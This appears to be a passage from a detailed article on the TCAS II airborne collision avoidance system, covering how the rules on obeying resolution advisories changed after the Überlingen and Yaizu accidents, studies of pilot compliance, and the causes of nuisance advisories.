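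ICAO was clearer in two less prominent places. In guidance attached to Annex 10, which mostly contains technical specifications for equipment, it warned pilots not to manoeuvre opposite to an RA. The BFU thought the warning belonged in Annex 2 or PANS-OPS. In training objectives sent to member states in August 1997, ICAO advised pilots to follow the RA if a controller's instruction conflicted with it. Both passages were guidance, so they had less authority than ICAO's rules and procedures.

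The training objectives also differed from PANS-OPS on crew discretion. They called for each airline to specify in advance when a crew need not follow an RA, rather than leaving the decision to the crew.

Other authorities and manufacturers wrote their own versions:

| Text | Instruction to the pilot | Room for judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Joint Aviation Authorities (a European regulators' body), training leaflet, 1998 | Follow the RA if it conflicts with the controller's instruction | "Should", not "shall" |
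| Tupolev Tu-154M manual, 1999 | Rely mainly on lookout and the controller; never manoeuvre opposite to an RA | The captain decides whether to follow the RA |
| German aeronautical information publication, 2000 | Follow the RA; never manoeuvre opposite to it | The pilot may disregard it after identifying the other aircraft by eye and deciding that no change of path is needed |
| FAA circular, 2001 | Follow the RA immediately | The crew may decline if following it would be unsafe, or if they definitely see the other aircraft and can ensure separation |
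| Manufacturer's pilot guide | Follow the RA without delay, even against a clearance | The pilot may invoke "Emergency Pilot Authority" |

Most of these favoured the RA, but the differences confused even people who knew the system. In a letter to the magazine Flight International in summer 2002, R. W. Gamblin, who had used the system worldwide, called the disparity "disturbing". He had understood from an article on the Yaizu near-collision that ICAO gave the controller priority, while European and British authorities gave it to the RA. But the ICAO procedures quoted by the BFU gave priority to neither.

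The manufacturer's description of the system as a "backup" to air traffic control caused a similar misunderstanding. A backup can be something that takes over when the main system has failed, as the designers intended, or something to use only when the main system is absent, which is closer to the Tupolev's manual. The guide explicitly told pilots to follow an RA that conflicted with their clearance, so Flight International overstated the case when it wrote, after the BFU's report, that the guide, like the Tupolev's manual, placed controllers' instructions above an RA.

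Like the manufacturer, the FAA used the word "backup." An FAA circular quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation described TCAS II as a "backup" to visual avoidance and air traffic separation, one sentence after calling it a "last-resort" system.

Controllers already had a fairly clear rule. Once a pilot reported an RA manoeuvre, ICAO prohibited the controller from trying to change the aircraft's path until the pilot reported returning to the clearance. Under the FAA's narrower 2001 circular, controllers would not "knowingly" issue instructions contrary to an RA. Both rules worked only if the controller heard about the RA. At Überlingen the controller gave his first order before the RA and never heard the Boeing's report, so a stricter rule for controllers would have made no difference.

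### The changes of 2002 and 2003

In July 2002, the investigators of the Yaizu near-collision asked ICAO to give the resolution advisory (RA) priority. They also wanted PANS-OPS to describe the danger of manoeuvring against an RA, and pilots to report a deviation before the conflict was over unless the manoeuvre made this difficult.

In a letter of 30 August, *ACAS Provisions and Operational Procedures* (2002), ICAO asked its member states to ensure that national documents and airline manuals stressed the importance of following RAs, even against a controller's instruction. It also asked for initial and recurrent training, and for pilots to demonstrate the correct response in their regular proficiency checks.

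The letter did not change any rule. ICAO supported its request with passages from Annex 2, Annex 10, the controllers' procedures and the 1997 training objectives. It listed PANS-OPS in an attachment but did not quote the sentence hardest to reconcile with the request, which gave pilots full authority to choose. The BFU includes this letter among documents published before the collision, but only the attached training objectives had been published by then.

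National and regional bodies issued their own reminders. The UK Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) told operators in *Flight Operations Department Communication 19/2002* that pilots should never manoeuvre opposite to an RA, because the two aircraft's systems might have exchanged data before selecting the RA's direction. EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Safety Letter* of November 2002 set out the pilot's and controller's duties side by side, but asked airlines only to "strongly encourage" pilots to follow RAs.

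The BFU had gone further on 1 October 2002. It recommended that ICAO require pilots to obey an RA, unless complying would be too dangerous, whether the contrary instruction came before, during or after it. This covered the sequence at Überlingen.

ICAO amended PANS-OPS in November 2003. The Flight Safety Foundation quotes the new wording, which differed from the old as follows:

| | PANS-OPS before | PANS-OPS from November 2003 |
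|---|---|---|
| Response to an RA | No explicit duty to follow it | Follow it immediately, unless this would jeopardise the aircraft's safety |
| Contrary instruction from a controller | No rule on which to follow | Follow the RA |
| Manoeuvre opposite to the RA | No explicit prohibition | Prohibited |
| Other aircraft in sight | Pilots search for it visually | Pilots follow the RA even if they believe they can see the aircraft and it is no threat |
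| Report to the controller | As soon as practicable | As soon as the crew's workload permits |

In May 2004 the BFU asked ICAO to make all its documents consistent with one another, and asked the FAA to have the manufacturer rewrite its guide. The BFU also wanted a rule against maintaining a vertical speed in the wrong direction. Without that rule, a crew already descending when they received a climb RA might think they could keep descending at the same rate, because they would not be starting a manoeuvre against the RA. ICAO addressed the same danger when it explained the 2003 amendment, warning that failing to manoeuvre could also lead to a collision.

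### The duties now

The current ICAO procedures, set out in EUROCONTROL's 2025 guide, keep the priorities of 2003. The pilot follows the RA at once, even if it contradicts the controller's instruction, and never manoeuvres in the opposite direction. The pilot reports the RA when there is time and then returns to the clearance.

In 2004 crews reported an RA as "TCAS climb" or "TCAS descent", while the current phrase, "TCAS RA", does not include the direction. If a controller's instruction contradicts the RA, the crew replies that they are unable to comply because of the RA.

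A controller who learns of an RA stops trying to change that aircraft's path and is no longer responsible for separating it from other aircraft affected by its manoeuvre. Under the ICAO wording that the BFU quotes, responsibility returns when the controller acknowledges that the aircraft is back on its clearance, or slightly earlier if the crew reports that the aircraft is returning to that clearance and accepts a new one. American controllers may still issue instructions that do not conflict with the RA procedure.

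### How much room the exceptions leave

Stall, wind shear and ground-proximity warnings take priority over an RA, because a crew that obeyed the RA might lose control or hit the ground. TCAS II automatically stops issuing RAs and spoken alerts during a wind shear or ground-proximity warning, and it issues no RAs for ten seconds after the warning ends. The guidelines quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation do not describe an automatic stop for stall warnings, so crews apparently have to apply that priority themselves.

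The exception for the aircraft's safety depends more on judgement. The 747's captain at Yaizu could have invoked it because he believed that a climb would stall the aircraft. Investigators later calculated, however, that the aircraft could still have gained some height.

Even a pilot with a good reason not to follow an RA should not do the opposite. A EUROCONTROL article published by the Flight Safety Foundation describes two Boeing 737 crews who received climb RAs at 37,000 feet, the highest level for which their aircraft were certified. One crew decided they could not climb and descended instead, towards an aircraft that was correctly descending. The second crew managed to climb only about 100 feet, but this added to the gap that the other aircraft was opening. EUROCONTROL advises that a pilot who doubts the aircraft can climb should at least stay level.

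Authorities have differed most over what a pilot may do after seeing the other aircraft. The German text of 2000 and the FAA's circular of 2001 both allowed a pilot to disregard an RA based on a sighting. ICAO removed this exception in 2003, explaining that the aircraft in view might not be the one that caused the RA, and that pilots can misjudge another aircraft's movement by eye, particularly at night. The crews who flew against their RAs at Yaizu and Überlingen both had the other aircraft in sight, so the exception would have applied in the kind of encounter where it was dangerous.

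The CAA, by contrast, wrote that pilots "should", not "shall", follow an RA, to allow for rare cases in which obeying might make matters worse.

### Why the rule has to be the same for everyone

The main argument for a common rule is that each crew's safety depends partly on the other crew's response. When both aircraft carry TCAS II, the first system to select a direction restricts the second. A crew that ignores its RA therefore loses its own protection and may also weaken the other aircraft's. The UK CAA's *GM1 SPO.OP.205 Airborne collision avoidance system (ACAS)*, the British version of European guidance, states that the other aircraft's system becomes less effective than if the aircraft ignoring its RA had carried no system at all. TCAS II is free to select a climb or a descent against an unequipped aircraft, but against an equipped one it may have to select the direction that fits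 an RA the other crew is not following.

The BFU also argues that a crew who first checked with the controller could use up the time they needed to escape. It accepts that the pilot should in principle make the final decision, but points out that the pilot has no better basis for that decision than TCAS II. The crew usually cannot tell whether the controller's instruction takes the RA into account.

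These arguments support a strong presumption in favour of following the RA, but not an absolute rule. A crew that receives a terrain warning, for example, needs to act on it because TCAS II does not fully account for terrain.

### Ladkin's objection

Peter Ladkin, a computer scientist at the University of Bielefeld, opposed making RAs compulsory. After the BFU's report he wrote to Flight International that "any mandatory manoeuvre must be known to work". He did not think TCAS II was known to work when more than two aircraft were involved.

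He had examined such encounters in *Technical Note RVS-Occ-02-02* (Ladkin, 2002). An RA can only send an aircraft up or down, so with three aircraft at least two may have to go the same way. In his simplest example, three level aircraft are about to meet at one point. One descends and the other two climb, and the system then has to separate the climbing aircraft by ordering one to climb faster and the other to level off. Ladkin calculated that the two would pass about 600 feet apart if these second orders came five seconds after the first manoeuvres were under way, and about 430 feet apart if they came after ten.

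He could not resolve a harder case. Aircraft A and B are flying towards each other at the same level while C descends from above. The system orders A to descend and B to climb. B is climbing towards C, so the system may order B and C to cross altitudes, which sends C down towards A. If A and C are already close, there may be too little time to separate them.

This example identified a gap in the analysis, but not a proven failure. In the abstract of his 2002 note, Ladkin stated that the system could not resolve certain three-aircraft conflicts, but in *Causal Analysis of the ACAS/TCAS Sociotechnical System* (Ladkin, 2004), he wrote that it was unknown whether the system could resolve this case. Researchers had proved the logic correct for two aircraft, under their assumptions, and had shown that methods that resolve conflicts pair by pair fail in some encounters with more than two aircraft.

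ICAO had explained a related limitation to pilots in its 1997 training objectives. TCAS II bases an RA only on aircraft it has classified as threats, so the RA may direct a pilot towards an aircraft not yet classified as one. If that aircraft becomes a threat, the system modifies the RA. ICAO nevertheless advised pilots to follow the RA. Neither following nor disobeying the RA resolves Ladkin's mathematical question, since a pilot who rejects an RA in a three-aircraft encounter still has to choose a direction, with less information and without coordination.

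### Did the Tupolev's crew believe in a third aircraft?

Ladkin's second argument was that the Tupolev's crew could reasonably have believed there was another aircraft nearby that neither they nor TCAS II could detect. They could see the Boeing ahead and to the left, but the controller reported traffic ahead and to the right. They might have concluded that the controller had ordered the descent to avoid this other aircraft. They would then have had reason to descend towards the Boeing, which they could see and might avoid, rather than risk climbing into an aircraft they could not see.

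In his letter, Ladkin wrote that the BFU's report confirmed that the crew had believed there was a third aircraft. The BFU found only that the wrong position had temporarily unsettled them, and the copilot correctly placed the traffic on the left. The timing is a greater problem, because the controller gave the wrong position 17 seconds after the RA, when the crew were already descending. A mistaken belief in a third aircraft could have helped to keep them descending, but it cannot explain their original decision to descend.

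Ladkin also argued that, allowing for the exceptions in the various texts, descending was the only choice consistent with all of them. His own evidence shows this is wrong, because he cites the German guidance as allowing a pilot to disregard an RA but not to manoeuvre against it, and the Tupolev's manual also prohibited such manoeuvres. His argument that the texts were contradictory is better supported, and the BFU had also found this.

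The imagined third aircraft remains a problem in principle, even if it does not explain Überlingen. A controller may know about an aircraft that TCAS II cannot detect, and following the RA may take the pilot towards it. This should be rare, because the controller's altitude information normally comes from the same transponder replies that TCAS II uses, but an aircraft without a working transponder could still have reported its height by radio. If a captain knew that such an aircraft was directly above, ICAO's safety exception would give grounds not to follow an RA to climb, but the captain would still have to avoid descending against it.

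### What remains of the case against a compulsory rule

Ladkin's objection is strongest against a rule with no exceptions, and neither the BFU nor ICAO proposed one. His standard of proof is also hard to apply consistently, because nobody has proved that controllers' instructions or pilots' own judgement will work in every encounter with three aircraft. The lack of a proof for TCAS II is therefore not by itself a reason to prefer them. It is better to compare the risks of following each, and for two equipped aircraft the need for coordination strongly favours following the RA.

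Ladkin was right that the reversal logic was faulty if it did not trigger a reversal when two aircraft were descending together on a collision course, and version 7.1 later corrected it. But the fault mattered at Überlingen only because one crew had flown against its RA. It was therefore a good reason to change the software, but not to let crews choose whether to follow an RA.

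## What simulator experiments and flight records show about pilots' responses

Since 2003 the rules have required pilots to follow a resolution advisory (RA), and TCAS II selects each RA on the assumption that they will begin responding after five seconds. But pilots often respond late, too gently or not at all. Estimates of how often this happens range from 1 per cent to more than 60 per cent of RAs, mainly because analysts count different things. Manoeuvring in the opposite direction to the RA, as the Tupolev's crew did over Überlingen, appears to be rare.

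### Experiments with airline pilots

Amy Pritchett, an engineer at the Georgia Institute of Technology, led a series of experiments in which airline pilots flew simulated arrivals into Dallas–Fort Worth. The simulated aircraft had a full version of TCAS, and a controller directed it through busy traffic. The researchers varied whether the controller pointed out the conflicting aircraft, whether that aircraft was flying as it should, and the direction it came from. *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories* (Pritchett and Fleming, 2013) reports that the researchers urged the pilots to use their best judgement. The experiments therefore tested what pilots would choose to do as well as whether they could fly the manoeuvre.

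Pilots complied fully in 68 per cent of runs, and on average they complied for 96.6 per cent of the time that a resolution advisory (RA) was in force. If both figures cover the same runs, pilots who did not comply fully were out of compliance for only about a tenth of the RA on average, although a few may have ignored it for much longer. The measure of compliance presumably excludes the time allowed for the pilot to react, since five seconds is a sixth of a 30-second RA.

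The group also had 18 airline pilots take a training course and then fly twelve traffic events, and compared them with 16 pilots who had not taken the course. The trained pilots disconnected the autopilot and reached the required vertical speed sooner. They also strayed less from their altitude, which matters because violent responses have injured passengers and crew. Fleming, Pritchett and colleagues (2013) report in *Reducing Aggressive Responses to TCAS* that existing training standards did not address this danger.

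The course made no significant difference to the overall percentage of time that pilots complied with TCAS. But *Training pilots for collision avoidance within a realistic operating context* reports that trained pilots complied more when the controller's information conflicted with TCAS, a situation the course had deliberately included. The crews at Yaizu and Überlingen had never practised handling such a conflict.

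In *Pilot Non-Conformance to Alerting System Commands*, Pritchett and Hansman (1997) used simulated approaches to closely spaced parallel runways to study whether pilots distrust alerts that do not match their displays. Pilots agreed with the alerting system significantly more often when the display and the alert were based on consistent criteria. The TCAS traffic display and alerting logic are mismatched in this way, because the display emphasises how near other aircraft are, while the logic mostly measures the time left before they meet. But when Pritchett's group later changed the traffic display, Pritchett and Fleming found no significant effect on compliance. A better traffic display may therefore be less useful than practice in handling a conflict.

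### What European radar recordings show

When TCAS II issues an RA, the aircraft's transponder can send the details to a radar station on the ground. In *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection*, Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) used these messages to study a year of traffic in the busiest part of European airspace, covering more than nine million flight hours. They could assess 1,032 of the 1,176 initial RAs that lasted at least eight seconds. The other 144 only prohibited certain vertical speeds, and the messages did not include the limits.

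The researchers judged each response in two ways. Method A strictly follows IATA's *Performance Assessment of Pilot Compliance with Traffic Collision Avoidance System Advisories*, guidance that the airlines' trade association wrote with EUROCONTROL. It compares the aircraft's vertical speed eight seconds after the RA with the speed that the RA requires. After the first results came out in 2020, experts objected that a pilot who was descending when told to climb might not be able to reach the required speed by then. The researchers added Method B, which compares the aircraft with what a pilot could have achieved after a five-second reaction and an acceleration of 0.25 g. For an order to climb, the threshold in feet per minute is:

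threshold after 8 seconds = the smaller of 1,200 and (v₀ + 3 × 483 − 300)

Here v₀ is the vertical speed when the RA began, 483 is the change in vertical speed that 0.25 g produces each second, and 300 is a tolerance for imprecise data. An aircraft that was descending at 1,500 feet per minute can still be descending at 350 feet per minute and count as following an RA to climb.

The choice of method makes a large difference, especially to the number of pilots who appear to have gone the wrong way:

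| Initial order | Number | Followed (A) | Opposite (A) | Followed (B) | Too weak (B) | No response (B) | Opposite (B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climb | 148 | 22% | 18% | 30% | 41% | 24% | 3% |
| Descend | 122 | 25% | 6% | 34% | 35% | 23% | 4% |
| Level off, usually from a descent | 353 | 42% | 41% | 65% | 24% | 5% | Under 1% |
| Level off, usually from a climb | 406 | 44% | 42% | 61% | 32% | 3% | 0% |
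| All of these | 1,029 | 38% | 34% | 55% | 31% | 9% | 1% |

Under Method B, the remaining responses were stronger than required. Under Method A, most of the remaining responses were too weak, and only about 5 per cent of the total were too strong.

IFATCA, the international federation of air traffic controllers' associations, has misleadingly repeated the Method A results as evidence that 34 per cent of crews manoeuvred in the opposite direction. Method A can classify a response as opposite even when the pilot is doing what the RA requires. For example, if an aircraft is climbing at 2,100 feet per minute when it receives the order "Level off", a pilot who responds exactly as the designers assume will still be climbing at about 650 feet per minute eight seconds later. In most of the "opposite" cases that Michalski and Drozdowski investigated, the pilot did comply, but well after the eight-second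 check, in one example more than 20 seconds after the RA. Method B counts a response as opposite only if the pilot changed the vertical speed in the wrong direction, which happened in 10 of the 1,029 cases.

The low figures for climbs and descents are harder to dismiss. Even with Method B's allowances, only about a third of these orders produced an adequate response, and nearly a quarter produced none. Allowing more time did not help, as 21 per cent of the pilots still under an order to climb were following it twelve seconds after the RA. The fact that some orders had ended by then does not explain this either. Pilots had been following 16 of the 57 climb orders that ended between the two measurements, about the same share as in the whole group.

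Pilots responded worst when flying level. Of the 38 aircraft in level flight that were ordered to climb or descend, 2 followed the order adequately and 24 did not respond at all. One possible reason is that a pilot flying level usually has to leave an assigned altitude to obey, whereas a pilot told to "Level off" often has to do only slightly early what the controller has already instructed.

Crews also had trouble when an RA changed. In five cases, the system reversed its initial RA, a feature that might have prevented the Überlingen collision. Under Method A, two crews followed the reversal correctly, one exceeded it, one responded too weakly and one flew the wrong way. When the system weakened an RA to "Level off" because the aircraft were already far enough apart, crews overshot in 63 of 138 cases. The researchers suggest the crews wanted to be sure of enough space.

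Under Method B, airline pilots followed 59 per cent of RAs, compared with 51 per cent for cargo operators, 41 per cent for military and other flights, and 40 per cent for business aircraft. The cargo and military figures are uncertain because there were only 35 cargo and 46 military cases. Crews of aircraft registered in Europe did not differ clearly from the rest.

Errors in these data can make pilots appear quicker or slower to respond than they were. The radar system updated every four seconds, so an RA could have begun up to four seconds before it appeared in the recording, giving the pilot longer to respond than the analysis assumes. But the tracking software can be slow to register a change in vertical speed, which makes a prompt pilot look late.

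Some crews would not have received an RA. In a 14-day subset of the same data, covering 122,068 airline flights, 696 flights spent at least five minutes above 10,000 feet with the system set to give only traffic advisories. Pilots may select this mode after certain failures, but the researchers believe most of these crews selected it by mistake. The system was out of service, switched off or not installed on another 1,715 flights.

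### Why the estimates differ so much

EUROCONTROL's *TCAS RA not Followed* (2017) lists earlier estimates that pilots did not follow between 1 and 35 per cent of resolution advisories (RAs). The lowest estimate came from keyword searches of databases, which miss events not described in those words. EUROCONTROL therefore surveyed pilots and received 3,800 replies from 90 countries. In the United States, the FAA and Lincoln Laboratory monitored RAs for six months. *Improving Pilot Understanding of TCAS Through the Traffic Situation Display* (Cleveland, 2013) reports that only 50 to 60 per cent of aircraft exceeded 400 feet per minute when the RA called for a climb or descent at 1,500 feet per minute.

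| Evidence | What counts as not following | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search, Europe | A matching entry in a database | 1% |
| Keyword search, worldwide | A matching entry in a database | 4% |
| Pilot survey | The pilot reports not following the RA | About 11% |
| European en-route data, 2011 | Wrong vertical speed (21%), no reaction (11%) or opposite reaction (3%) | 35% |
| Pritchett's simulator | Any lapse during the run | 32% of runs |
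| US monitoring | No more than 400 feet per minute when the order was for 1,500 | 40–50% of climb and descend orders |
| European radar, Method B | Any response that is weak, absent, opposite or excessive | 45% |
| European radar, Method A | The same, with less allowance for reaction time | 62% |

If only absent and opposite responses count, the radar data give 10 per cent under Method B and the 2011 data give 14 per cent, both close to the survey's 11 per cent. The survey may not capture weak responses, because a pilot who responded weakly would probably remember having followed the RA. The match may be partly coincidence, since the survey was voluntary and covered a different period and region. But it suggests that roughly one RA in ten gets no useful response, while a larger number get a response that is slower or gentler than the designers assumed.

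Pilots' survey answers gave no sign that the type of RA made a significant difference to whether they followed it, but radar data showed that crews followed "Level off" about twice as often as an order to climb or descend. This discrepancy could also come from what pilots remember as following an RA. A pilot who climbs at 700 feet per minute instead of 1,500 may remember following the order, but the aircraft gains less than half the intended height in the same time.

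Pilots' responses look better in simulator results than in flight records, and some of the difference probably comes from the setting. Pilots in an experiment on collision avoidance expect something to happen, and those in the training study met twelve traffic events. In the survey, by contrast, about 64 per cent of pilots reported no RA in five years. One European airline recorded an RA about once in every 6,500 flight hours. A simulator also carries no risk of injuring passengers, which might make some pilots more willing to manoeuvre sharply. However, simulators let researchers give every pilot the same conflict and see whether a contrary instruction changes the response. Radar data come from real flights but don't show what the pilot saw, heard or intended.

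### An order that pilots misread

The clearest cause of wrong responses was the wording of one resolution advisory (RA). In version 7.0, "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" meant that the pilot should reduce a climb or descent to 2,000, 1,000, 500 or 0 feet per minute. The spoken words gave neither the direction nor the amount, so the pilot had to read both from the instruments. It was also the most common RA, accounting for up to two-thirds of the total.

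Many pilots increased their vertical speed when ordered to reduce it. David Learmount's *Eurocontrol forced to reissue guidance on correct responses to anti-collision alerts* describes an Airbus A319 that received this order while climbing to 26,000 feet. Its pilot climbed much faster, and the aircraft nearly collided with another.

Even a correct response could cause trouble. A pilot who reduced the climb rate to 1,000 feet per minute was still climbing, and EUROCONTROL found numerous cases in which crews following the order flew through their assigned level. This often triggered another RA in the aircraft above or below.

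The replacement in version 7.1, "Level off, level off", describes a manoeuvre that pilots perform on every flight. The new wording appears to have worked. In the 2022 radar study, which assumed that every aircraft had the new version, only 1 of 759 "Level off" orders led a pilot to change vertical speed in the wrong direction by Method B's criteria. Nobody applied that method to the old order, so the size of the improvement is unknown. A milder problem is that 28 per cent of the responses were too weak. Pilots are supposed to level off at once, but Michalski and Drozdowski mention a common view that many do so only when they reach a level that controllers use.

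### Other reasons for not following an RA

Pilots who disregard a resolution advisory (RA) most often explain that they could see the other aircraft. In the survey, this explanation accounted for more than 70 per cent of the RAs that pilots had disregarded without a valid reason. The rules have not accepted it as a justification since 2003.

However, pilots' sight of the other aircraft cannot explain most of the weak responses recorded on radar. If it did, pilots should comply less often at low altitude, where aircraft approach each other more slowly and are easier to see. Under Method A, pilots followed 18 per cent of climb orders below 10,000 feet and 25 per cent above, which are both poor rates. The survey is better evidence about deliberate refusals, though some pilots may have given the explanation that seemed easiest to defend.

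Pilots can also follow a controller's instruction instead of the RA, as earlier accidents and incidents showed. Crews did so in three of the seven events that EUROCONTROL uses as illustrations. In one of the three, the crew also had the other aircraft in sight, so the two causes can reinforce each other. Selected cases cannot show how common this is, and neither can radar data without recordings of the radio. In the training experiment, practice with such conflicts increased compliance, which is better evidence that they affect behaviour. In a circular quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, the FAA adds that crews may hesitate because they fear FAA scrutiny after they leave a clearance.

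Other pilots reject an RA because it looks wrong. In one of EUROCONTROL's examples, a crew did not obey an order to descend because the other aircraft was below them and climbing. An American pilot quoted by Cleveland objected to "Descending into an airplane that is clearly descending". Such orders can be correct, since descending increases the gap if the aircraft below will have climbed through the pilot's level before the two meet. But the pilot cannot see the calculation, and nothing in the cockpit shows that the system's warning times change with altitude. Pilots who have not learned this may think the system is wrong.

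Katz and colleagues warn that unneeded alerts can distract pilots and reduce their trust in later advisories. This is plausible, particularly when the other aircraft is about to level off 1,000 feet away. However, a radar track does not show whether a pilot ignored a resolution advisory out of distrust or reacted too slowly.

Airlines can more easily separate these causes, because they have recordings from their own aircraft and can interview the crews. Commercial and legal restrictions have kept most of that information from outside researchers. IATA planned to add measures based on Method B to its shared flight-data system in 2025, which would let participating airlines judge their crews by the more realistic standard. EUROCONTROL has recommended that airlines use such data to give feedback to the crews involved.

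## Unneeded, false and harmful advisories in service

Pilots have some reason to distrust resolution advisories (RAs), because in most cases the aircraft would probably have passed safely without one. An RA is a nuisance advisory if the equipment is working as designed but the crew or controller considers the RA unnecessary. A false advisory comes from wrong data or from radio signals that do not correspond to any real aircraft. Even a justified RA can do harm if the response injures someone or takes the aircraft towards other traffic.

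### The level-off problem

Suppose a controller has cleared an airliner to climb to 10,000 feet while another is flying level at 11,000, so that they will pass 1,000 feet apart vertically. EUROCONTROL's *RAs and 1000 ft level-off manoeuvres* (2003) gives the arithmetic for a climb of 3,400 feet per minute. At this altitude, TCAS II projects the climb 30 seconds ahead, when the aircraft would be 1,700 feet higher. If the two are also converging horizontally, TCAS II issues an RA when the climbing aircraft is 1,700 feet below the other and still 700 feet below its assigned level, even if the autopilot is about to level off.

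The same calculation shows how much depends on the rate of climb:

| Rate of climb | Height gained in 30 seconds | Where the RA comes |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 ft/min | 750 ft | No RA, because the aircraft levels off first |
| 2,000 ft/min | 1,000 ft | At about the assigned level |
| 3,400 ft/min | 1,700 ft | 700 ft below it |
| 5,000 ft/min | 2,500 ft | 1,500 ft below it |

The 1,000-foot standard dates from about 1950, when most airliners climbed and descended at 500 feet per minute and took two minutes to cover that distance. A modern jet can cover it in 12 seconds.

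A fast climb can also trigger an advisory in another aircraft that is flying level. In one case that EUROCONTROL describes, an Embraer 145 was climbing at about 7,000 feet per minute towards its assigned level of 17,000 feet, and a Saab 340 was level at 18,000. The Embraer's crew received an advisory to slow their climb when they were 2,100 feet below their assigned level. Six seconds later they were still climbing at 6,600 feet per minute, and the Saab's crew received an advisory to climb, although they were correctly holding their altitude.

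The same RA is essential if the climbing or descending aircraft fails to stop. One major European airline reported 498 such failures, known as level busts, in the two years to June 2002. In one case, the crew of an Airbus A320 misheard a clearance to 33,000 feet as 32,000 and descended towards a Boeing 767 at that altitude. The controller did not catch the mistake in the crew's read-back. Both crews followed their RAs and passed 1,570 feet apart vertically. In a similar event before Europe required TCAS II, a Boeing 737 descended through its assigned level towards an MD-81, and the two came within 100 feet vertically and 0.4 nautical miles horizontally. Until an aircraft reaches its assigned level, its altitude reports may not show whether it will stop there.

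### Slowing down, moving routes and changing the autopilot

ICAO recommends a vertical speed of no more than 1,500 feet per minute in the last 1,000 feet before an assigned level, if the crew know that another aircraft is at or approaching the next level. This works when only one aircraft is changing altitude. If one is climbing and the other descending, both at 1,500 feet per minute, they close 1,500 feet in 30 seconds, and an RA is still possible. Crews also cannot reduce their vertical speed on their own initiative if the controller has assigned one to keep traffic apart.

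Airspace planners can move the routes instead. By 2003 controllers were keeping arrivals at Geneva 2,000 feet from departures out of Lyon, and Paris had delayed the descent on one arrival route by four nautical miles. EUROCONTROL reports that neither change significantly affected capacity.

Another idea is to give TCAS II the altitude selected in the autopilot. EUROCONTROL concluded in 2003 that this would require a radical redesign without improving overall safety. A system that relied on the selected altitude could withhold the RA when the autopilot failed to level off there. Autopilot faults caused about a fifth of the level busts reported at two major European airlines.

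Airbus changed its newer aircraft so that, after a traffic advisory, they reduce their vertical speed earlier as they approach the selected altitude, if the autopilot or flight director is on. The function is on every A350 and on A320-family aircraft built since early 2021. The SESAR Joint Undertaking's *VR-TCAP Validation report for new possible altitude capture laws*, a 2011 study for the European programme to modernise air traffic management, tested a similar function in simulation. The function made resolution advisories (RAs) in 1,000-foot level-offs about 30 times less likely. It could cause additional RAs when an aircraft climbed or descended past another one, but the researchers considered this rare enough to accept.

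Changes to TCAS II itself have involved compromises. In comments published by EASA, Boeing objected that the "Level off" order in version 7.1 could cause excessive manoeuvres and further unwanted advisories. Those effects may be the trade-off for an order that pilots rarely misread. ACAS X should reduce unneeded alerts further.

### How often advisories occur, and how many are unneeded

Drozdowski (2021), in *Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS)*, gives the best European figure, one initial RA per 7,260 flight hours. It comes from the same pre-pandemic radar recordings as the study of pilots' responses. Airlines' own recordings gave higher rates, between one per 3,400 and one per 6,700 hours on short- and medium-haul aircraft. The difference may be partly due to where those aircraft fly, because the radar covered only one region. TAs are much more common, occurring about once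 every 10 to 16 flights.

The SESAR study instead assumed one RA per 800 flight hours, half of them unneeded, and estimated from this that the new autopilot function would reduce unneeded RAs from one per 1,600 hours to one per 50,000. The RA rate measured in Drozdowski's data is about nine times lower than the assumed rate, so these absolute figures are unreliable, but the estimated 30-fold reduction does not depend on the assumed rate.

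American data show a different pattern. Olszta and Olson (2011), in *Characterization and Analysis of Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance Resolution Advisories*, examined 36,689 RAs that radar recorded around five large urban areas in 2008 and 2009. They used software to sort the encounters by flight path and by the vertical gap at closest approach. In about 66 per cent, the gap was roughly 500 feet, and in another 7 per cent, aircraft were levelling off 1,000 feet apart. They concluded that about three-quarters of the RAs may have come from normal, safe procedures.

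In the United States, 500 feet is a normal vertical distance between an airliner on an instrument flight plan and a light aircraft under visual flight rules. TCAS II issues an RA when the vertical distance is under 600 feet and the aircraft also pass near enough horizontally. The 500-foot cases therefore do not result from TCAS II misjudging a level-off.

Whether these RAs count as unneeded depends on the definition. Under ICAO's formal test, an RA is a nuisance unless, without the system, the aircraft would have been simultaneously within 750 feet vertically and 2 nautical miles horizontally (1.2 nautical miles below 10,000 feet). If a light aircraft passes half a mile away from an airliner and 500 feet below it, an RA is justified by this test, even if both pilots are following normal procedures. An RA is a nuisance if an aircraft successfully levels off 1,000 feet from the other. Olszta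 and Olson did not apply the test, and the share of nuisance RAs they reported could have been much lower if they had.

In the European data, separation minima were intact at the start of more than two-thirds of RAs, but some of those aircraft might have come much closer without the RA.

Many of the American RAs also required no change of path. When both aircraft were level and 500 feet apart, 90 per cent of the RAs only prohibited a climb or a descent. Of all RAs linked to 500- or 1,000-foot spacing, 15 per cent required a climb or descent, and these made up about 11 per cent of the whole sample. RAs that only prohibited a change of path were much less common in Europe, at 13 per cent of initial RAs.

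Even within the United States, the causes of RAs vary with altitude. Above 18,000 feet, where all aircraft must fly under instrument rules, 1,000-foot level-offs accounted for 71 per cent of RAs. A change to autopilots could therefore prevent many RAs at high altitude but would prevent few of those involving light aircraft near airports.

### Visual separation and parallel approaches

A pilot who agrees to keep another aircraft in sight may pass close enough to trigger an RA. TCAS II has no information about the agreement, and ICAO's rules require the pilot to follow the RA anyway.

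Parallel approaches cause a similar problem, because they bring aircraft close together by design. In the tightly controlled airspace around the busiest American airports, these approaches account for about 16 per cent of RAs, according to Olszta and Olson.

A few of these RAs come from a safeguard in the calculation of tau, the estimated time to closest approach. SKYbrary's *TCAS II RAs during parallel approaches due to tau–cap mechanism* (2023), a technical paper by EUROCONTROL, describes aircraft that received RAs on parallel approaches while about one nautical mile apart horizontally and 600 feet vertically. Dividing distance by closing speed gives an accurate tau only if the aircraft are on a collision course. If they are flying straight and will miss each other, the result is:

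tau = t + (m/v)² / t

Here t is the true time to closest approach, m is the distance between the aircraft at that point, and v is their relative speed. If two aircraft will pass half a nautical mile apart at a relative speed of 120 knots, tau falls to 30 seconds when the true time is 15 seconds, then rises to 50 seconds when the true time is 5 seconds.

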